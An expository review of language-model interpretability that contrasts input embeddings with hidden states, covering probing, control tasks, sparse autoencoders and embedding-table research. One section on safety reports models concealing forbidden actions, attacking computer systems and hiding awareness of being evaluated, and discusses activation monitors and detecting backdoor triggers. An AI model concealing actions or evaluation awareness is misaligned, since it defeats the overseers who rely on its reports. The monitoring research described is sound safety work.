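The way to get a single vector for a word with the least computation is to run the model on the word alone. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared this with averaging the word's hidden states over natural sentences. Using 2,005 words from four collections of human ratings, they checked whether the word pairs with the most similar vectors were also the ones people rated most similar. Averaging did much better than using the word alone, in BERT and in the other models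 they tested. A model has probably almost never been given a word on its own in training.

Averaging also reduces noise. A word's hidden state in sentence $j$ can be written as $m + c_j$, where $m$ is what all its occurrences share and $c_j$ is the effect of the sentence. If the effects are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $n$ sentences varies around $m$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Ethayarajh found that a word's occurrences differ more in later layers, so later layers need more sentences to reach the same precision. Results for BERT-base fit this account. The table gives the best layer's correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 and on SimVerb-3500, a similar collection for verbs.

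| Sentences in total | Average per word | SimLex-999 (best layer) | SimVerb-3500 (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.46 (layer 1) | 0.30 (layer 1) |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.50 (layer 3) | 0.35 (layer 3) |
| 500,000 | 250 | 0.51 (layer 3) | 0.39 (layer 4) |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.51 (layer 3) | 0.39 (layer 4) |

The shift was larger in BERT-large, where the best layer for SimLex-999 moved from 1 to 6 to 15 as the number of sentences rose from 100,000 to 500,000 to a million. A claim that word meaning "is in the early layers" may therefore partly reflect how many sentences the researcher averaged over. In RoBERTa-base, with 100,000 sentences, layer 0 (the embedding layer, if the numbering follows the usual convention) did best on all four word-similarity collections.

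An average hidden state also depends on how often each sense appears in the sentences. In the invented two-dimensional model, "bank" had the hidden state (2.5, 1.5) after "river" and (1.5, 2.5) after "savings". One sentence of each kind gives an average of (2, 2), while nine about savings and one about a river give (1.6, 2.4). Neither average matches the hidden state in any of the sentences.

A template avoids this problem by putting every word into the same sentence. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared templates with averages in eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether a model's hidden states group 5,000 nouns in the same way as its answers do. In their main test, they showed the model a noun with 16 others and asked which two were most related to it. They ran 313 such trials for each noun, pairing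 it with every other noun once. They then correlated the similarities between nouns in these answers with those in the hidden states. They also measured how well each model's hidden states agreed with those of the other seven.

| Text around the noun | Correlation with answers (mean over layers) | Depth of best match | Agreement with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 web sentences, averaged | 0.35 | about 72% | 0.57 |
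| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.43 | about 30% | about 0.8 |
| Instructions for the 16-word task | 0.46 | about 30% | about 0.8 |
| Instructions for a free-association task | 0.46 | about 30% | about 0.8 |

Changing the text moved the best layer from the first third of the network to the last third. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over natural sentences mixes senses and topics, which dilutes the information about the word itself. The templates also improved the match with FastText, a set of static word vectors, from 0.15 to 0.21, so similarity between the task instructions and the task can't fully explain the better match.

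But the template makes some of this agreement easy to get, because the words before the noun are always the same and all differences between the hidden states come from the noun. The higher agreement between models applies to nouns in that template, and their hidden states may differ more in ordinary text. The study also left out layer 0, so it doesn't show how the input embeddings would have scored.

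The two studies are compatible, since a definition question is a much more natural input than a bare word. Together they suggest that the input text should suit the claim being tested. Averaging over many sentences suits a claim about a word's typical use, while a template suits a comparison between words. A claim about "the representation of *bank*" in general should hold under both methods. The effort involved discourages this check, because averaging requires a large body of text and a run of the model for every sentence, as *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) points out.

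### When a probe only identifies the token

A probe that predicts words' parts of speech from a late layer can score well without using context. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the probe could identify each word and return its usual tag. A probe on layer 0 can do nothing else, since a word's embedding row never changes. Researchers therefore usually attribute only the difference between the two probes' scores to context. If, to use invented numbers, the late-layer probe is right for 970 of 1,000 words and the layer 0 probe for 900, that difference is 70 words, or 7 percentage points.

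Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how easily a probe can succeed by memorizing words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags follow no rule of language, the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task the probe's selectivity.

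They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear one can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, the most common method for keeping probes simple, did not.

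Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to extract from that layer.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech data, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in a control task "love" is either always a noun or always a verb. The best solution is therefore pure memorization, which makes the task a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which would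 make it the least selective probe in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Random tags depend only on which word is present, and the vectors hold that information.

A control task measures a probe's ability to exploit word identity, but not what a hidden state adds to the word. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this gap and points out that subtracting the layer 0 score, as in the invented example, can hide part of what context contributes. Suppose the late-layer probe gets 90 of the 100 words that the layer 0 probe misses, but only 880 of the 900 that the layer 0 probe gets right. The total is still 970, so subtraction gives 70, although the late layer supplied 90 new correct answers. In the extreme case, a hidden state that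 recorded part of speech only for ambiguous words would score below layer 0, and subtraction would suggest that it added nothing.

Conditional probing therefore gives the probe both vectors at once. If $B$ is the layer 0 vector and $h$ the hidden state, the measure is

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and the zero vector fills the empty place. In the example, a probe with both vectors could get up to 990 words right, and subtracting 900 gives the correct 90.

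Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to RoBERTa, using linear probes and measuring performance in bits. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers under simple subtraction, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available at layer 0 faded. The part that layer 0 doesn't supply persisted much deeper into the network. In ELMo, conditional probing halved the second layer's deficit in part-of-speech information, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. It did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment in RoBERTa.

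The result of conditional probing depends on the type of probe. A linear probe adds up separate evidence from the input embedding and the hidden state. If the hidden state records only that a word doesn't have its usual tag, a linear probe can't use this information, because the tag it implies depends on the word. Conditional probing therefore measures what the chosen type of probe can gain from context, which may be less than the hidden state contains.

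### Layer 0 as a control

Layer 0 has also served as a control outside linguistics. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalp of one person reading Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time for about 49 hours. They trained decoders to match each recording with a vector for the word on the screen, taken from layer 0 or layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the decoders also included a small transformer that could use the recordings for earlier words.

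The decoder's score is how often the right word was among its ten best guesses from a pool of 512 word presentations, minus the same figure for shuffled predictions. A hidden state at layer 20 reflects the whole preceding text, so a decoder could score well by recognizing the passage without recognizing the word. To check for this, Marquardt and colleagues replaced each prediction with one from another moment in the same recording session, which preserves information about the passage but not the word. They also drew all the candidates from a single session, so that recognizing the passage would not help.

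| Target vectors | Transformer | Overall gain (points) | Gain after replacement | Gain within one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | no | 7.9 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Layer 0 | yes | 7.9 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Layer 20 | no | 11.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Layer 20 | yes | 19.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

Overall, the best layer 20 setup seems two and a half times as good as the best layer 0 setup, but the two are nearly equal, at 7.8 and 7.5 points, when all candidates come from one session. Without the layer 0 condition, readers could easily have mistaken layer 20's 19.8 points for a measure of how well the decoder recognized words. Replacing the predictions accounts for only about 5 points of the 12-point gap between the setups, so some of the rest may come from combining weak evidence about the word with evidence about the passage.

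These gains are probably too large, because Marquardt and colleagues had no separate test set and chose the best point in each training run. The layer 0 targets are also imperfect for words split into several pieces. For example, "corkscrew" gets only the row for its last piece, "crew".

Layer 0 is a strong baseline for part of speech because most words have a usual one. It contains almost no information about some other properties. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) examines one of these, who did what to whom. The embedding table supplies the same rows for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so the difference can't come from the table.

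This argument needs some care because the models tested add position vectors at layer 0, so a probe could identify the biter by picking whoever is mentioned first. The task largely rules out this shortcut. The model receives a question, such as "Who took a walk?", followed by a sentence, and a linear layer marks where the answer starts and ends. This layer scores each position separately, so information about the question can reach it only through attention.

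Griffiths and Musolesi compared pretrained blocks with blocks that still had their random starting weights, rather than probing layer 0. In both cases, they trained only the token embeddings and the answer layer. The pretrained blocks scored 36 to 45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, while the random ones scored 24 to 26. Pretraining the blocks therefore helped, but the embeddings could also adapt to the task. In a stricter version, they trained only the answer layer and the embedding of the token that separates the question from the sentence. Pretrained blocks still had a statistically significant advantage in the two largest of the four models, all of which are small (at most 57 million parameters outside the embeddings).

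### Features that mostly record tokens

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which has become a standard tool of interpretability research, instead looks for whatever directions best describe a large collection of hidden states. It is a small network that converts a hidden state $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

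$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature and has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training reduces the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of active features low. Researchers then label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly.

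This training rewards features for common tokens. A token's identity makes up a large part of many hidden states, and some tokens occur millions of times in the training text, so a feature for each of them removes much of the error. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They detected such features by running each token through the model with only the start-of-text marker before it and recording which features responded strongly. They also labelled the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand, and more than half simply responded to particular tokens, including "Pier", "told" and "example".

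An autoencoder feature for the word "told" is accurate, but it only identifies a word that readers can already see in the text. If a large share of the interpretable features are like this, their number is a poor measure of how much of the model's processing of context the autoencoder has explained.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy gives the autoencoder the token for free. They add a table $T$ with one row per vocabulary entry, so that the reconstruction at a position with token $t$ becomes

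$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b + T[t]$$

Each row of $T$ starts as a scaled-down copy of the hidden state that its token produces with no text before it, and training then adjusts the row. $T$ is much like an embedding table for the middle of the network, and the features only have to describe what the table leaves out.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, autoencoders with the table reconstructed hidden states equally well with about 25% fewer active features. Across the layers Dooms and Wilhelm tested, these autoencoders reached the ordinary autoencoder's final quality 6 to 10 times faster in training. Fewer than 5% of the features now responded to any single token. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each autoencoder for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The score for one common design rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table. They describe this result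 as preliminary because the sample is small.

The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B, although those autoencoders were trained only briefly. Neither model is large by current standards, and a bigger model's hidden states may depend less on the current token. The method also doesn't account for token pairs, and several of the features it produced still respond to short fixed phrases, such as a number followed by "feet" or "meters".

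In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of single tokens, using the average of the hidden states within each chunk. This averaging largely cancels the effects of individual words and leaves what the words in the passage have in common. Bommasani and colleagues did the reverse when they averaged one word's hidden states over many sentences to cancel the effects of the sentences and leave the word.

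One study compared chunk features with those of an ordinary autoencoder at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, sampling 1,000 features from each autoencoder. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. By this test, 34.8% of the chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of the ordinary ones.

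Another test concerned backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The word "wait" often signals backtracking, but it also appears in unrelated sentences such as "Please wait by the entrance." After Wang and colleagues removed such cue words, the chunk features still detected 66% of the backtracking, while features from ordinary autoencoders detected less than 5%.

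Averaging alone doesn't remove all surface detail, since a phrase or formatting style that recurs throughout a chunk remains in the average. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a version to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model processed separately. This training rewards information that the two chunks share even if their wording differs. One test was to find another passage from the same document that had few words in common with the first. This version ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level method.

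Chunk features can't show which token something happened at, so they are better suited to questions about topics and reasoning than to questions about how a particular word affects the next one. Even among chunk features, about two thirds failed the test for high-level content.

### Labels that change with the texts

Labelling a feature or a neuron by its most activating texts can also give different results depending on which collection of texts is searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this by accident while studying individual coordinates, or neurons, of BERT's final layer for *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an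 object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and labelled the neuron with confidence.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran a larger test with about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random selections, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is special. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

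"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives several reasons why a direction can seem to mean different things in different text collections. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, and even a linear classifier can tell the collections apart. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster and resemble each other, regardless of what the direction means elsewhere. Annotators also differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.

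Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. For 0.8% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common in all four collections, and for another 0.8% it became steadily less common. By chance, a steady change would occur in any one collection only 1.7% of the time, and agreement across all four would be extremely rare.

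The remedy is to test a label on several kinds of text before relying on it. This should also apply to features from sparse autoencoders, since researchers often label them in the same way. Checking texts in which a feature is inactive also helps. Wang and colleagues required their feature descriptions to match texts that activated the feature but not texts that left it inactive. However, the top-activating texts from one broad collection could still leave out uses that occur elsewhere.

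### General facts and particular facts

Input embeddings don't have this sampling problem, so a finding that the row for "winter" lies towards "cruel" and away from "kind" is true in every text that contains the word. But it doesn't show how the model represented "winter" in any one of those texts, where the surrounding words may have had more influence than the input embedding.

A hidden state can provide evidence about how a model processed a particular sentence. For example, a probe might show that the hidden state at "bank" represents the side of a river. The token's input embedding cannot provide this evidence because it is the same in every sentence. However, researchers must test a sample of other sentences to see whether the finding holds more widely, and the result can depend on the layer, the prompt template or the corpus. Changing an input embedding affects every text that contains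 the token, while changing a hidden state affects a single run.

Even a measurement as simple as vector length can give opposite results for input embeddings and hidden states. In Korun (2026), *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, GPT-2 Small continued three types of prompt: nearly empty ones such as "It is", ambiguous ones, and ones that combined technical terms the model had almost certainly never met together. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times for each kind of vector. After the unfamiliar technical prompts, the generated tokens had the longest input embeddings in all 20 runs, but the shortest last-layer hidden states in 19 of 20.

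The rows reflect which words the model chose, while the hidden states reflect the computation that led to the choice. Korun attributes the length of the rows to rarer vocabulary and suggests that the shorter length of the hidden states means lower confidence. The experiment doesn't test the suggestion about confidence, and the difference in hidden-state length was statistically significant in at most 4 of the 20 runs for any pair of prompt types.

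## Why the input layer is studied less

Kozlowski and colleagues, who study the embedding table, write that most interpretability research on language models has focused on activations inside the blocks. Papadimitriou and Prince, who also study the table, call research on how training shapes it "comparatively sparse". A count of published papers supports both groups, which matters because researchers have an interest in describing their own topic as neglected.

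### A count of 233 papers

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey published by Zhang and colleagues in January 2026 and updated in April, lists 233 papers and labels each with the main part of the model it studies.

| Main object of study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 84 | 36% |
| MLPs and attention together | 37 | 16% |
| Attention | 36 | 15% |
| Individual neurons | 35 | 15% |
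| Sparse autoencoder features | 18 | 8% |
| MLPs | 12 | 5% |
| Token embeddings | 11 | 5% |

Even the 5% overstates how much the embedding table is studied, because the label "token embedding" covers almost anything about individual tokens. At least nine of the eleven papers don't study the table's rows. Five of those nine are about which tokens or stored attention values a model can drop to save computation. The other four are about the steps of written reasoning, or about hidden states that a model feeds back to itself in place of tokens.

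The survey also describes nine methods, six for finding the part of a model responsible for a behaviour and three for changing it. Only gradient detection explicitly lists input embeddings among the things it usually applies to. This method picks one output of the model, such as the score $F$ of a possible next token, and gives each position in the prompt the score

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i^0} F \cdot x_i^0$$

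The gradient is the same kind of error signal that trains the table, but calculated for one chosen output instead of the loss. The score estimates how much $F$ would fall if the vector at position $i$ were zero. It can indicate whether "river" or "along" contributed more to a prediction in one prompt, but not what the row for "river" contains.

Other methods use the input vectors only as a starting point. To find where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, causal tracing adds random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which disrupts the prediction. It then restores hidden states from a run without the noise, one at a time and only from after the input, to see which bring "Seattle" back.

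The count is itself biased toward work on the transformer blocks, because Zhang and colleagues searched for terms such as "neuron", "circuit" and "sparse autoencoder". They also gave each paper a single label. Their list omits Land and Bartolo's study of undertrained tokens and the work by Kadlčík and colleagues on numbers. The 5% therefore describes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computation, better than it describes all research on language models.

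Researchers are still studying the embedding table. *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026) applies the interpretability method COH to learned token embeddings, after forcing all their entries to be non-negative. It scores each feature by comparing the 20 tokens that activate it most strongly with the 20 nearest neighbours of the best-matching token in an ordinary embedding table. It reports interpretable features, but this test is weak if, as Shravan found, a token's nearest neighbours are mostly variants of the same word. A feature that only grouped "run" with "Run" could then score well.

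*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) is a less encouraging example. It looked for linguistic abstraction in both attention heads and input embeddings, using two established approaches, one of which maps embeddings to interpretable properties. The paper calls the result a post-mortem and warns against relying on such methods to debug or compress models.

LatentLens, the method that describes a hidden state by comparing it with stored hidden states, came from a project that moved away from the input layer for practical reasons. Krojer and colleagues recount that they first compared image vectors with the static embedding table. In one model, 40% to 60% of the vectors were interpretable, more than earlier work had led them to expect, and they planned a paper about that. Then some of them asked what happened in later layers, and the team eventually replaced the static table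 with contextual vectors. They could interpret far more vectors this way, so they made the new comparison the subject of the paper.

No general argument against studying the embedding table was needed there, but five arguments could explain why it is studied less overall. Researchers state some of them outright, though usually to make another point, so it is an inference that each one contributed to the table's neglect.

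### A lookup does no computation

The input layer looks like a poor place to start reverse-engineering how a model turns text into a prediction, because it only fetches a row from the embedding table, which leaves no steps to explain. Shravan writes that the table takes no part in "any non-trivial computation" and is a fixed mapping from tokens to vectors, but says this to argue for replacing the table to save memory, not to advise researchers on what to study.

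Whether a step counts as lookup or computation depends partly on how the model is stored. In Pythia, the first MLP receives only the token's own embedding, so it has one possible output per vocabulary entry. A developer could calculate all these outputs once, save them in a second table and delete the MLP without changing the model's predictions. A step that researchers now regard as computation would then be a lookup, though its content would be just as worth studying.

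Researchers also can't interpret the computation in the blocks without the vectors it operates on. Kamoda and colleagues multiplied an attention head's matrix by rows of the embedding table and found that GPT-2's first attention layer matches "iens" with "sap". The matrix alone would not have shown which tokens were matched. Papadimitriou and Prince make the broader point that all the information that distinguishes one input from another starts out in the token embeddings.

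So the premise is true of the act of looking up a row, but it gives no reason to ignore what the row contains.

### Earlier research already covered word vectors

Before transformers, a large literature examined the geometry of word2vec and GloVe vectors. Papadimitriou and Prince contrast that period with the present focus on later layers. Researchers may now skip the input embedding table because the older work settled the matter. Papadimitriou and Prince don't make this claim, but it is a plausible inference because a study showing that similar words have similar rows can easily look like a repetition of results from 2013.

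However, the older results don't necessarily apply to transformers. Pythia's embedding rows reflect relatedness between words, such as "car" and "road", much less than GloVe vectors do. Transformer embedding tables also contain word fragments and unused entries, and in tied models the same table is used as the output matrix, which affects its values. Standard sets of word vectors have no close counterpart to any of these.

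Kozlowski and colleagues also point out that researchers haven't applied the main lesson of the older research to large language models. In word2vec, directions for related properties overlap, and researchers treat the overlap as meaningful. Research on large models more often starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. On that view, overlap is a side effect of having more features than dimensions. If changing one feature disturbs another, researchers tend to regard the disturbance as random and try to reduce it.

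The disagreement predates both kinds of model. Kozlowski and colleagues cite an argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, early researchers on neural networks, that when representations overlap, what a network learns about one thing automatically applies in part to similar things, and that giving related features perpendicular directions would lose this benefit.

The two views make different predictions about editing a row of the embedding table. If overlap were random crowding, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" should have no systematic effect on whether a model calls winter "kind". The results of editing the Gemma models supported the older view. Researchers who thought there was nothing left to learn about the table would have had no reason to run this test.

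### Tokens are often not words

*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (Bochkov, 2025) gives the example of "wRiTe", which a tokenizer may split into single letters. A large model still processes it as the word "write". None of the letters' embeddings means "write", so the meaning must come from how the transformer blocks combine them. If many words reach the model in pieces, the embedding table may seem the wrong place to look for meaning.

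Researchers who study the input embedding table often find that a word has no single entry in it. Kozlowski and colleagues had ratings for 360 ordinary English words and had to drop 59 because they weren't single tokens. In the vocabulary that Pythia and OLMo share, about 28,000 of 50,688 entries are whole words or the beginnings of words, and most of the rest are pieces that continue a word.

The problem is much worse in some other languages. Bochkov measured the average number of characters per token in several tokenizers:

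| Language | GPT-2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.07 | 4.21 | 3.96 |
| Finnish | 2.32 | 2.78 | 2.86 |
| Georgian | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.07 |

A Georgian character takes up several bytes, and GPT-2 usually splits it into more than one token. A typical token of Georgian text is therefore only part of a letter, so its row in the embedding matrix can hold very little information about any Georgian word.

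But hidden states, like the rows of the embedding table, come one per token. When a word such as "northeastern" is split into pieces, researchers use the hidden state at the last piece, and they don't judge hidden states in general by the one at "ort". Detokenization also starts from the rows of the pieces, so knowing what those rows contain should help explain it.

Little is known about what the embedding table's rows for word pieces contain, partly because studies leave them out. Papadimitriou and Prince, for example, left them for future research.

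### Safety questions depend on context

The most persuasive reason is a shift in research priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could affect AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

Anthropic wants monitors that read a model's activations directly because the model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another motive for reading activations is to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems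 or tried to conceal forbidden actions, and to learn what a model was "thinking" and "what contextual factors drove its decisions".

Researchers can't answer either question from the embedding table. Suppose the word "test" appears in two prompts, and the model treats only one of them as an evaluation. The row for "test" is the same in both, so the difference must arise later. A monitor at layer 0 could detect only which tokens are in the text, which it could also learn by reading the text.

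Hidden states can instead reveal beliefs that a model doesn't state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that uses two copies of a language model, trained together. One describes a hidden state in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the hidden state. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

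Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither team gives its new priorities as a reason to avoid the embedding table. Both changes are too recent to explain why researchers studied the table so little earlier, but they suggest that these teams won't study it much more soon.

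Kozlowski and colleagues reply that the embedding table consists of weights, so a relation between its rows "influence[s] all inferences" that involve those tokens. If the row for a word naming a group of people pointed towards "cruel", that association would enter the model every time the word appeared. Auditors who sampled only hidden states could miss the association or attribute it to the sampled texts.

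Some recent safety research does use fixed weights, though not those in the input embedding table. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies the neurons inside MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the context. Neurons selected without any training detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

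The rows of the embedding table are only partly comparable to neurons. A neuron is useful for detecting a particular situation because it can stay inactive until that situation arises, whereas a row enters the network whenever its token occurs, regardless of the situation.

The comparison between a model before and after fine-tuning may transfer better. By the gradient rule, fine-tuning an untied model changes the rows of tokens absent from the fine-tuning data only through weight decay, so any other change to a row means that its token was in the data. If someone had trained the model to show a hidden behaviour in response to a rare trigger word, that word's row might stand out. Shone and Dunlap didn't test this, and it would fail for the many fine-tuning methods that freeze the embedding table.

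### Training with pictures of tokens

The remaining argument is that the embedding table doesn't matter much because the blocks can build meaning without it. Bochkov argues that meaning emerges in the blocks and is not a property of input embeddings, and tested this by training models whose input vectors contain no learned information.

The procedure draws each token's characters side by side in a fixed font and resizes the picture to 32 × 32 pixels, which gives a vector of 1,024 pixel values. Principal component analysis then converts this vector to the model's width. Because the models are also 1,024 wide, this step only shifts and rotates the vectors without discarding anything. A last step scales each vector to length one. The vectors stay frozen during training, while comparison models with the same architecture learn their embedding tables in the usual way. The models have between 0.2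 and 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens.

Two of the largest models, one with frozen input embeddings and one with a learned table, had nearly identical loss curves. The learned table has 131,072 rows of 1,024 numbers, or 134 million parameters, and training them made little difference to the loss.

Bochkov puts more weight on the results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the frozen model scored 22.29% and the one with a learned table scored 11.37%. Bochkov concludes that the frozen model reasons better and suggests that "representational interference" is the reason. A learned table has to tell tokens apart and also place similar tokens close together, and these goals may conflict.

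MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average, and both models score below that. A difference between two scores below chance doesn't show that either model can reason about the questions. A score as low as 11% probably means the model often failed to produce a valid answer, or the scoring method penalized something unrelated to knowledge.

Results for individual subjects strengthen this suspicion. Two of the frozen models used the vocabulary of Mistral Nemo, an existing model, instead of Bochkov's own. In astronomy, the ten models scored as follows:

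| Input vectors | Vocabulary | Scores in astronomy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Bochkov's | 9.9, 13.4, 15.2 |
| Frozen pictures | Bochkov's | 20.3, 22.6, 23.0, 27.1, 27.3 |
| Frozen pictures | Mistral Nemo's | 5.1, 8.0 |

With the Nemo vocabulary, models with a frozen table scored lower than any model with a learned table. No model combined a learned table with the Nemo vocabulary, so these scores don't show that freezing does harm. They do show that the choice of vocabulary can change the score by more than the gap Bochkov attributes to interference.

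Some frozen models scored well above 25% in a few subjects, and one reached 37.9% in professional medicine. But Bochkov lists only subjects in which at least one model exceeded 27%, and the model that scored 37.9% has no counterpart with a learned embedding table. A model that favours one answer letter can also score above 25% in a subject where that letter is correct unusually often.

The loss curves are also evidence against the interference explanation. If a learned table made training harder, the frozen model should have reached a clearly lower loss, but the two models' losses were almost the same.

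In another experiment, Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black and white pixels. A 0.2-billion-parameter model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. The model evidently doesn't need any particular information in its input vectors to learn, as long as they differ from token to token, but their content affects how quickly it learns. Pictures of tokens also carry some information, since tokens with similar spellings can look alike.

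The transformer blocks may partly make up for what the frozen table lacks. The first block's MLP can turn each token's picture into a more useful vector, much as GPT-2's first MLP seems to do with its tied embedding rows. It couldn't reproduce an arbitrary learned table exactly, because an MLP of the usual proportions has only about 8.4 million parameters at this width. But a good approximation may be enough, in which case the frozen model would still have something like a learned embedding, in the first block instead of the input layer.

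### Computing the vectors from spelling

Shravan's training experiment is better controlled in some respects. It replaces the learned table in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a code based on the bytes of each token. If token $v$ consists of the bytes $b_1, \dots, b_m$, its input vector is, up to a scaling factor,

$$x = \left( \sum_{k=1}^{m} e_{b_k} \otimes e_k \right) P$$

The vector $e_{b_k}$ has a 1 at the entry for byte $b_k$ and 0s elsewhere, and $e_k$ does the same for position $k$. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ combines them into a longer vector whose single 1 marks that this byte occurs at this position. The code is fixed, and the learned matrix $P$ maps it to the model's width.

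Tokens that share many letters in the same positions get similar codes. The codes for "run" and "runs" share three ones, so their cosine similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3}\sqrt{4})$, or 0.87. The similarity is 0.86 for "compute" and "commute", which share six of seven letters but have mostly unrelated meanings. Shravan acknowledges that such pairs leave more work for the first attention layers.

Both versions trained on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with three random starting points each. The model with the byte code reached a validation loss 2.5% (0.083 nats) lower than the model with the learned table, which means it assigned about 9% higher probability to the correct next token on average (geometric mean). The gap was consistent across the three runs, and the model with the byte code needed about 30% fewer training steps to match the other's final loss.

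The 2.5% difference doesn't necessarily show that a learned table is worse than a spelling code, because the two models also differ on the output side. The baseline ties its input and output matrices. The byte code can't be tied because its width differs from the model's, so that model needs a separate output matrix. Unlike a shared matrix, a separate one can specialize in prediction, which could account for some or all of the difference.

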